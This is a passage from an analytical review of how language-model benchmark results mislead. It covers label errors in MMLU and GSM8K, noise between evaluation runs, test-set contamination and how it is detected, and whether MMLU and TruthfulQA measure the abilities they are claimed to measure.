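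If the best models all score near 100% on a valid benchmark, they have most likely mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Current models can do school arithmetic, for example. A saturated benchmark like this is still useful for detecting when a model has got worse, but it's nearly useless for showing that a new prompt improves a strong model.

### Wrong reference answers

Benchmarks contain mistakes, so the ceiling can be lower than the 100% assumed so far. The reference answer may be wrong, or the question may have no single right answer. A perfect solver loses points on such questions unless it happens to give the reference answer.

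For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether that option matched the reference answer. They found problems in over 9% of the sample, and the paper estimates that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with problems in 57% of the questions checked. One of its reference answers is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. In college chemistry, the software that copied the questions had sometimes turned part of a long question into option A and lost option D. Some law questions don't specify a country, although the answer differs between countries.

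Because 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty, a model that scores 90% could have as little as 3.5 points of real improvement left. It probably has slightly more, because models are marked correct on some faulty questions. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the reference answer about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models had memorised the answers.

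Removing the faulty questions changed the order of the models. In college chemistry, Qwen2 72B fell from first of ten leading models to eighth, and GPT-4 Turbo rose from last to joint first. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first, and its score rose from 57% to 93%. (Gema and colleagues describe this as a move from 16th to first, but the earlier rank comes from a much longer list of models.) These examples come from the subjects with the most errors. Each rests on about a hundred questions or fewer, so the differences between most of the models could be due to chance, both before and after the correction. The audit gives good reason to distrust rankings by single subject, but it is weaker evidence that the order on the full benchmark is wrong.

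GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only the sound questions counted, but removing faulty questions can't by itself explain a drop that large. A model that gets 91 of 100 questions right has only 9 wrong answers, so its score can fall to 43% only if at least 84 of the questions are faulty. Virology, the subject with the most faulty questions, had 57 in 100. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the answer format or a filter that blocked some replies.

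Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up parts of fifteen older benchmarks, including GSM8K. They gave each question to several strong models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the reference answer. They corrected the reference answer if it was mistaken and removed the question if it was ambiguous or contradictory. One contradictory GSM8K problem describes ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second. They call the result a platinum benchmark, because a model should be able to score 100% on it. They report an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but their breakdown lists 26 removals and one correction in a sample of 300 questions, which is 9%. Both figures could be too low, since the procedure misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the reference answer.

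If 9% of the questions are faulty, scores of 95% mean that models often give the expected answer to a flawed question, perhaps because the intended reading is easy to guess. Wrong labels therefore limit scores only loosely, but they can penalise a good method. If a self-checking prompt leads a model to point out that the number of stalls is inconsistent, the script marks the answer wrong. Son and colleagues used such questions in SOOHAK, collecting 99 submissions that reviewers had rejected as ill-posed and giving credit only for identifying the flaw. The best model scored 49.5%.

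Label errors don't explain all the remaining mistakes on easy benchmarks. On most of the fifteen platinum sets, no model that Vendrow and colleagues tested got everything right, even though the tasks were simple. In one question that most of the models failed, someone stirs coffee with a pen and it "got full of ink". The model has to say whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Cleaning up a benchmark can therefore reveal some room for improvement that had looked like noise. But the cleaned-up version has fewer questions, and the remaining errors may be too few for the paired test.

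Harder benchmarks can have more label errors because fewer people are able to check the answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Tier 4 had 50 problems, of which 19 needed correcting or removing, so a model could not have scored 98% on the old version without reproducing some of its mistakes. Better answer keys may therefore explain part of the rise from below 10% to 98%, but not most of it, because the other 31 problems needed no change.

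Checking every question by hand is slow, so a framework from the Stanford AI Lab flags questions with odd patterns of right and wrong answers across many models. An LLM judge reviews the flagged questions before experts do. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the framework ranked highest were flawed. Epoch AI began publishing audits of other people's benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Checking such audits before choosing a dataset could help researchers avoid flawed benchmarks.

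### Noise from how the test is run

The standard error of a benchmark score accounts for chance in the choice of questions and, for a single run, in the model's random sampling, but not for differences in settings, software or hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the effects of these differences on open reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their main test was AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

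One study ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices a model makes as it generates text. On AIME 2024 and a similar 40-question contest, the standard deviation across runs was 5 to 15 points. A method tested only once on AIME can easily gain or lose two questions by luck.

Decoding settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, shifted a model's average score by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, shifted it by up to 8. No single value suits every model, so Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning these settings separately for each one. Too short an output limit also reduced scores, because it cut off unfinished answers.

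Even with identical settings, the same model's average score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters with different graphics processors. Small rounding differences can change one token, and everything the model writes afterwards may then change. The model s1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 in one popular evaluation program and 17.7% in another, while a different model scored the same in both. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI also found many variables that affect scores and that evaluators rarely disclose. Copying a baseline's score from another paper is therefore risky on a small benchmark, even if the model and the questions are the same.

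Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under one set-up, with ten runs for each AIME contest and three for MATH-500. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Extra training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | none (baseline) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
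| FastCuRL | reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none (baseline) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | imitation of worked solutions | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning, but these almost disappeared in the re-test. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that of the methods applied to the R1-Distill models, only DeepScaleR brought a robust improvement. The models FastCuRL and II-Thought improved on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers had fitted the training to the older contest. The gains from training on worked solutions from a stronger model held up well on both contests.

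Some of these verdicts are harsher than the data warrant. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare gains with the spread of individual runs, but the average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run. FastCuRL gains 4.7 points on AIME 2025, and the spreads they report imply a standard error of about 2.0 for the difference, so lucky random seeds are unlikely to explain the gain. STILL-3 gains only 1.7 points there, with a standard error of 2.6, so their scepticism about that gain is justified.

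However, repeated runs can't make up for having too few questions. Ten runs on AIME give a fairly good measure of how a model does on those 30 problems, but it could do better or worse on another 30. The R1-Distill baseline scored 6.4 points lower on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one. MATH-500 scores are much steadier, with a spread of 0.3 points between runs for the same baseline, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scores 85% on it still has considerable room to improve. MATH-500 would therefore be a better test of a modest gain than AIME.

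Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The method Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain far too large to be noise. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9%, so the method did not beat the standard alternative.

### How an easy benchmark hides a working method

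A good method can also look worthless when a model already scores near the top of a benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K by 17.9 points. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested the technique on two of Google's newer models. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one chain of thought, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo concluded that a gain of 1.6 points is hardly worth 15 times as many tokens and that the technique has become wasteful for strong models.

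The conclusion about cost is sensible for these problems, but it doesn't show that voting has become less effective at correcting errors. Voting cut PaLM's error rate from 43.5% to 25.6%, a reduction of 41%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 2% to 0.4%, a reduction of 80%. Measured by the share of errors removed, it worked about twice as well on the newer model, whose gain was only 1.6 points because at most 2 were possible. The two experiments used different benchmarks and numbers of samples, so the comparison is loose, but it is evidence against the idea that voting has stopped working.

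The 1.6-point gain is significant if Pro was tested on all 500 questions, but not if it was tested on 250. Loo used 250 for the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and gives no number for Pro. With 500 questions, Pro's errors would have fallen from ten to two. The vote could have fixed eight questions and broken none, fixed nine and broken one, or fixed ten and broken two, and each of these results is significant on the paired test. With 250 questions, errors would have fallen from five to one, and no combination is significant.

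Loo also argues that too many samples can hurt, because Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15. The evidence is weak. Loo did not report a significance test, and with 250 questions, one answer is worth 0.4 points, which was Flash-Lite's entire gain on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. A second language model, rather than a vote count, picked the most consistent answer in these experiments, so accuracy could also have fallen because that model had trouble comparing 20 long solutions.

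A better test of self-consistency on modern models would use problems that they get right about half the time. An 80% reduction in errors would then be a gain of about 40 points, which 50 questions would be enough to detect. Loo suggests much the same for future work, and notes that both benchmarks may be too easy for the models in the study.

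## When test questions were in the training data

A benchmark with accurate labels and plenty of room for higher scores can still mislead if the model saw its questions during training, a problem called contamination. Benchmarks are published on the internet, where developers also get training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems alongside the official solutions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) notes that questions also spread through forums, blog posts and teaching material. Developers often remove training text that shares long runs of words with a test, but paraphrases and translations get past such filters. According to *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), a model that has overfitted a benchmark can also pass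 the overfitting on to a smaller model that learns from its outputs, even if those outputs contain no test questions.

### What recall does to a measured gain

Contamination raises a model's score, but its effect on a comparison between two methods is less obvious. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to a fraction $r$ of the questions. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the method's gain on the other questions and $g_{\text{mem}}$ its gain on the memorised ones. The measured gain is

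$$G = (1-r)\,g_{\text{new}} + r\,g_{\text{mem}}.$$

If the model recalls 40% of the answers regardless of the method, $g_{\text{mem}}$ is zero and a true gain of 10 points is measured as 6. A method that raises accuracy on the unfamiliar questions from 50% to 60% raises the overall score from 70% to 76%. The recalled questions also contribute nothing to the paired test, so a 500-question benchmark has only the statistical power of a 300-question one. The share of errors removed is a fifth both on the unfamiliar questions and overall, so it is safer to compare across benchmarks than the gain in points.

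Memorised answers can also inflate a method's measured gain. Suppose the model has memorised 40% of the answers, and the baseline prompt brings out 70% of those while the new method brings out 95%. The measured gain is then 10 percentage points even if the method doesn't help with unfamiliar questions. This could happen if the method's prompt resembles the text in which the model first met the questions. A method that makes the model write in an unusual format might instead lower the score, because the model fails to recall answers that it would give with the baseline prompt.

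A reviewer therefore can't tell from contamination alone whether a new method's published gain is too large or too small.

### Newly written twins of a test

The most direct check is to write new questions similar to the old ones and see whether models do worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K that annotators wrote without help from a language model. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at nearly every size, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

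This comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard. When people had to pick the one GSM1k question out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, also did about equally well on both, but they solve so few problems that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

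For a model that scores around 70%, a difference between the two sets has to exceed about 3.6 points to be significant. The largest drops are clearly real, but many of the smaller ones are weak evidence on their own. The consistent pattern within a model family is stronger evidence.

A model's score can drop on new problems even if no test questions leaked. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose between saved versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was moderate. A model may also have trained on test questions without showing a drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one, but its developer is unlikely to have removed test questions from the training data for that model alone. It was probably good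 enough to solve the new problems anyway.

### Altered copies

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, and each altered question can be compared with its original. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 PhD students altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. A simple alteration, usually a change of numbers, keeps the same method of solution. A hard alteration changes a few words so that the old method no longer works. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit next to one another, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order and the second must sit between the other two, so the answer is 1/36.

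OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple alterations and 78.5% on the hard ones. The hard problems are more difficult, so the drop alone isn't evidence of recall. The wrong answers are better evidence, because models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem, which wasn't in the prompt. Huang and colleagues attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorised solutions, an estimate based on only 20 cases.

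The simple alterations are a cleaner test. Because the 279 problems came from both the training and test portions of MATH, they also show how exposure to a problem affects a model's score. MetaMath-13B, a small maths model, solved 32.3% of the problems from the training portion but only 7.3% after the students made simple alterations. On problems from the test portion, its score went from 5.2% to 7.8% after the alterations. Most of the other models also did about as well on the altered test problems as on the originals, so exact recall probably added little to their scores on these problems.

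### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) automated the alterations by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filling in each template 50 times. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals. They suggested contamination as one explanation and concluded that language models do not reason formally.

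Critics first objected to the statistics. A score of 85% on the 100 original questions has a standard error of 3.6 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) tested each model separately and found no significant difference between the original and altered questions for 21 of the 25. One of the other four, Llama3-8B, did better on the altered questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues responded with their own test, under which nearly all the differences were significant, but it treats the score on the 100 originals as exact. They accept that the differences would not be significant under the critics' approach, and say that extensive statistical testing would add little to the paper.

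Ivanova and colleagues' test is too conservative, though, because it ignores the link between each altered question and its original. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and refitted it on 2,000 random resamples of the templates. They re-ran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in accuracy for 8. Chance would produce a significant change for about one of the 20, so the effect is real for some models but far less general than the original paper implied.

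The other objection is that the altered questions are harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the paper's own example replaced a total of 62 with a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers in this one template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through addition errors, but Llama3-8B's by less than one. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers are larger across the dataset as a whole. When they accounted for this, the change in performance was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For one model, phi-2, the change also disappeared when the model wrote a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests weak arithmetic. A method that lets a model use a calculator could therefore appear to eliminate memorisation on such a test.

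For two other models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. All the models they tested are older and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

*GSM-Symbolic* reported that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% when an irrelevant statement was added to each question. A March 2026 re-test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 used new statements, because the original ones were never public. It reproduced the large drop at first. But when GPT-5.5 checked the 945 added statements, it judged only 117 to be clearly irrelevant. One of the rejected statements gave last season's weight for the bags in the question, which a careful reader might take into account. With the 117 irrelevant statements, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was significant.

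Ambiguous questions may therefore explain much of the original result. The evidence isn't conclusive, since 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points and the new distractors may differ from the old ones. The two auditor models also differed in what they classified as irrelevant, with one keeping 12% of the statements and the other 36%.

### Completing truncated questions

A model that has never seen a question can rarely guess its exact wording from the first half. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the continuation matched the rest exactly:

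| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. The figures for AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model, make it hard to argue that it succeeded because competition problems are predictable. Together, these results are about as close to proof of contamination as possible without the training data. A low score is weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase or remember only the answer.

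Still, a model that can recite a question may not depend on recall to solve it. Huang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model. Its score on problems from the MATH test portion fell from 58.3% to 53.9% after simple alterations, a difference of five problems out of 115. The sample is small and the model version is different, but the model could apparently still solve most of those problems with new numbers.

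### Reinforcement learning on Qwen models

Contamination matters especially for research on reinforcement learning, much of which tests Qwen models on MATH-500. For example, the 15-point gain that Hochlehnert and colleagues found when they re-tested Oat-Zero was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that could complete more than half of the truncated questions. Several papers had reported that training with random or wrong rewards improves Qwen's scores. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, but found that Llama gained little or got worse. They considered whether training might bring out memorised answers, or whether Qwen might be so good at maths that almost any training helps.

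To separate the two, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. The answers often have many decimals, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be paid. The model instead got partial credit for coming close:

$$R = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

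where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They ran separate experiments on 5-step and 10-step expressions, each with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher than its best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination rather than mathematical strength explains the strange gains on MATH-500.

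That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. RandomCalculation is uncontaminated, but it tests only arithmetic and uses a different reward, so random rewards might fail there for reasons unrelated to memorization. New competition problems in the style of MATH would have been a better control. The result for correct rewards is more solid. It shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model on questions it has never seen, so contamination of MATH-500 is no reason to dismiss such methods altogether.

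### A likelihood test and what its score means

Zawalski and colleagues' test, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), works on any model that reports the probabilities of tokens. It computes the average log-probability of a question's tokens, then puts another question from the same dataset in front and computes it again. The score is the share of questions that became less likely:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i < 0]$$

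where $\Delta_i$ is the change in average log-probability for question $i$. An unfamiliar dataset usually becomes more predictable after an example, because the model picks up its style. If the model was trained on the dataset, it already knows the style, and the extra text disrupts the memorised sequence.

On models with public training data, CoDeC almost perfectly separated datasets used in training from those that weren't. It gave Qwen2.5 a score of 100% on the GSM8K training set, which Alibaba had deliberately trained on, and 27% on the test set, which Alibaba had tried to keep out. But it can raise false alarms, as when it gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scores above 99% on every dataset, apparently because training for chat had made the model poor at continuing plain text.

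Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, applied CoDeC to the datasets they used to evaluate their own method, which trains a model to write its solution as a graph of operations that a program then carries out. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
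| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 70.8 | 78.1 | 0.0 |

Pythia is an older model whose training data predates both benchmarks. Qwen3-4B scored three times as high as Pythia on MATH and about twenty times as high on GSM8K, from which Senatorov and colleagues conclude that much of the MATH test set is "solvable by recall". That doesn't follow, because the score is the percentage of questions that became less likely after the model was given an example, which doesn't measure whether it can answer them from memory. Even an untrained model scores around 50%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence on their own. The comparison with Pythia does suggest that the newer models were trained on more text of this kind, but training on many similar maths problems could have the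 same effect as training on the test questions.

Senatorov and colleagues built the audit's test sets from pools of about 7,000 GSM8K problems and 10,000 MATH problems. The official test sets contain 1,319 and 5,000 problems, so most of the GSM8K pool and about half of the MATH pool must come from the official training sets, which developers are free to use. High scores on those training problems would not be evidence of cheating, but the problems are still a poor test of a new method.

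GSM8K+, which was meant as a control, keeps the GSM8K word problems but redefines the four arithmetic operators differently from problem to problem. Senatorov and colleagues argue that its score of zero leaves memorised text as the only explanation for the high GSM8K scores. However, Zawalski and colleagues warn that added labels and formatting lower the score even for data the model was trained on, because the model learns the format from the example. The operator definitions probably lowered the GSM8K+ score in the same way. The word problems also keep their original wording, so a model that had memorised them should still recognise them.

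The paper also attributes the graph method's poor result on MATH to contamination. The method averaged 19%, compared with 61% for ordinary reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning. The paper's explanation is that free-form reasoning could exploit memorised solutions. If so, the gap should grow with contamination. It is smallest for Gemma (22 points), which has the lowest CoDeC score of the four models, but Falcon, which has by far the highest score, has a smaller gap than Qwen (44 points against 55). It seems at least as likely that the graph method did badly because many competition problems are hard to express as a short chain of arithmetic operations.

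### Clean questions and their costs

Writing new questions is the safest remedy, but it takes work. Zhang and colleagues drafted 2,108 problems to get the 1,205 in GSM1k. They dropped about a third because a second person reached a different answer, and others because they failed a quality audit or had answers of the wrong size.

Exams and competitions provide new questions that researchers don't have to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (Pyeon, Heo and colleagues, 2025) used the maths section of South Korea's university entrance exam, which seven people typed up within two hours of its release so that no model could have trained on it. But the exam has only 46 questions, and models of the GPT-5 family got full marks in some settings, where no method could have improved their scores. Models trained after such an exam comes out may also have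 seen its questions.

New test questions can be generated without limit. O'Brien and colleagues do this by changing the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign mean multiplication or adding a constant to every result. Each random seed produces a new test, and the models' scores varied little between seeds. A model that sticks to ordinary arithmetic gets about 20% of the answers right by coincidence. GPT-5 reached 87.2% after 512 examples of the new rule, and 96.4% when the prompt also stated the rule.

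Such a test measures how well a model follows an unfamiliar rule, and a method may help with that without helping on ordinary problems. Mistakes are also easy to misread. On GSM8K+, Qwen3-4B's stated answer matched the redefined answer 0.2% of the time and the original GSM8K answer 42% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this to memory, but a model that ignored the new definitions and calculated as usual would give the same answers.

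Researchers can also use a model trained before the benchmark came out. This requires no new questions and allows a full-sized test, but the model may be too weak or too old for the result to apply to current ones. Zhang and colleagues could evaluate only two models that predate GSM8K. An older model's training data may still include the test questions if they were published before the benchmark. MATH, for example, consists of competition problems, many of which were probably online before anyone collected them into a dataset. The training data for Pythia and OLMo, another open model, is public, so researchers can search it for the test questions.

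## When MMLU and TruthfulQA measure something other than the claim

A gain can be large, repeatable and free of contamination and still fail to support a paper's claim, because the method may have improved some other ability. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is intended to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to argue that a questionnaire measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

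### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six large conferences. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts kept 445 and answered the same questions about each. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended thing, and 16% reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test. These percentages are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect), but any plausible correction would still leave the 16% figure far below 100%.

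As a worked example, they assess GSM8K and call it generally valid for grade-school maths. Their reservations start where people read a score as a measure of logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the total score doesn't show which of these a model lacks. Bean and colleagues suggest labelling how much of each skill a problem demands. They would also let the model answer with an expression that a program evaluates, so that slips in arithmetic stop counting as reasoning errors. (They think contamination has probably raised GSM8K scores as well, though the GSM1k results suggest this for only some models.)

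When a paper tests a method, the most informative questions are those whose answers the method fixes or breaks. A prompt that makes the model restate the problem may fix misreadings, and a calculator fixes arithmetic, but both would appear in a results table as better mathematical reasoning. A one-point gain on GSM8K can consist of 23 fixed and 10 broken answers, which one person could sort by type of error in an afternoon. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of error analysis to benchmark builders, and it is at least as useful for people testing methods.

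### Questions that need knowledge and questions that need steps

Many MMLU questions are poor tests of reasoning because they involve hardly any steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points to subjects such as management, philosophy and logical fallacies, where a model can often answer by recalling a definition. One question mainly requires knowing that *argumentum ad ignorantiam* is the appeal to ignorance. By contrast, counting the numbers from 25 to 100 takes a small calculation and doesn't require a memorised answer.

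Sorting MMLU questions by subject only partly separates knowledge from reasoning. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) used 33 of the 57 subjects as tests of knowledge and excluded the other 24 as reasoning-based or unclear. The knowledge list includes college physics and college chemistry, which many people would have excluded. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need some of both.

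A more direct approach is to see which questions a reasoning method helps with. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, did this for chain-of-thought prompting, with 14 models of the time and 20 datasets. These are GPT-4o's scores, in per cent, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 35.2 | 73.3 | 38.1 |
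| GSM8K | 58.8 | 95.8 | 37.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.0 | 72.1 | 17.1 |
| MMLU | 83.4 | 87.5 | 4.1 |

Sprague and colleagues split the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The group with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the accuracy gain from reasoning before answering. On the rest, answering directly was almost as accurate.

The split probably exaggerates the contrast slightly because it depends partly on what the model wrote. A question counts as mathematical if the model solved it with an equation. But the wider literature shows the same pattern. In 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%, which Sprague and colleagues don't count as a success because chain of thought uses more computation.

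The exceptions included StrategyQA and MuSR, two datasets with questions designed to take several steps, where many models also showed gains. Scores also improve on MMLU's moral scenarios subject, apparently because each question requires the model to make two separate judgements and combine them. A gain there may come from keeping track of the answer format rather than from better moral reasoning.

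The mixture of questions makes MMLU's total score ambiguous. STEM subjects contain 3,153 of the 14,042 test questions, or 22%. A method that raises accuracy by 10 points on only these subjects gains 2.2 points overall. A method that improves recall and raises accuracy by 3 points on only the other subjects gains 2.3. A reader who sees only the total can't tell these two methods apart.

### Does MMLU measure two abilities?

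Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, argue that the total score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts. They took the answers of 1,000 open models and fitted a standard model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then fitted a version in which each model has one ability for STEM questions and another for the rest. The two-ability version predicted unseen answers better. Overall rank followed non-STEM accuracy more closely than STEM accuracy, and the top 50 models by total score left out roughly 22% of the top 50 for STEM.

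The body of the paper supports a weaker claim than its abstract makes. The two abilities correlate at 0.965, so a model that is good at one is nearly always good at the other. Paquin and Jain also tried to predict each question's difficulty from features of its wording, including an estimate of how many reasoning steps it needs. The nine features together explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. STEM is also a poor stand-in for reasoning, as they acknowledge, since college biology is largely recall and formal logic is classed as non-STEM.

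But the high correlation doesn't make MMLU a good test of reasoning methods. The models ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, and over that range larger models do better at nearly everything. A correlation between models doesn't show that changing one model will affect both abilities. For example, chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4o enormously with maths but only slightly with MMLU as a whole.

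### Thinking can improve recall

A model that does better on MMLU because it thinks for longer may not be reasoning its way to the answers. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be turned on and off, on mostly simple factual questions that don't break down into steps. All three models did better with thinking on. Thinking helped no more with questions marked as complex than with simple ones, although there were few complex questions.

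Two mechanisms seem to be involved. To isolate the first, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on one dataset, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the additional tokens themselves were useful. (The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried on older models had not helped with maths.)

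The second mechanism depends on what the model writes. The real thoughts tended to list related facts. The researchers extracted a short list of these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the list to the model with thinking off. The model recovered most of the benefit. If the recalled facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise argues that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored, rather than derive them from other facts.

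A prompt can therefore help with recall and do nothing for maths, which is roughly the reverse of the 2024 result. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions, but the same cue didn't help the models on MATH. The paper's explanation is that training on checkable answers had already taught them to reason well about maths.

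All these experiments used questions without answer options. MMLU supplies options, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, and thinking may help less with recall there. Still, an MMLU gain could come from calculation, recall or cues in the options, so it is weak evidence that a method improves reasoning. Authors who use MMLU should at least report separate results for the questions that need calculation.

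### How TruthfulQA works

TruthfulQA was originally a free-answer test. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. Just over half of TruthfulQA was therefore filtered against GPT-3, though the whole benchmark is commonly described that way.

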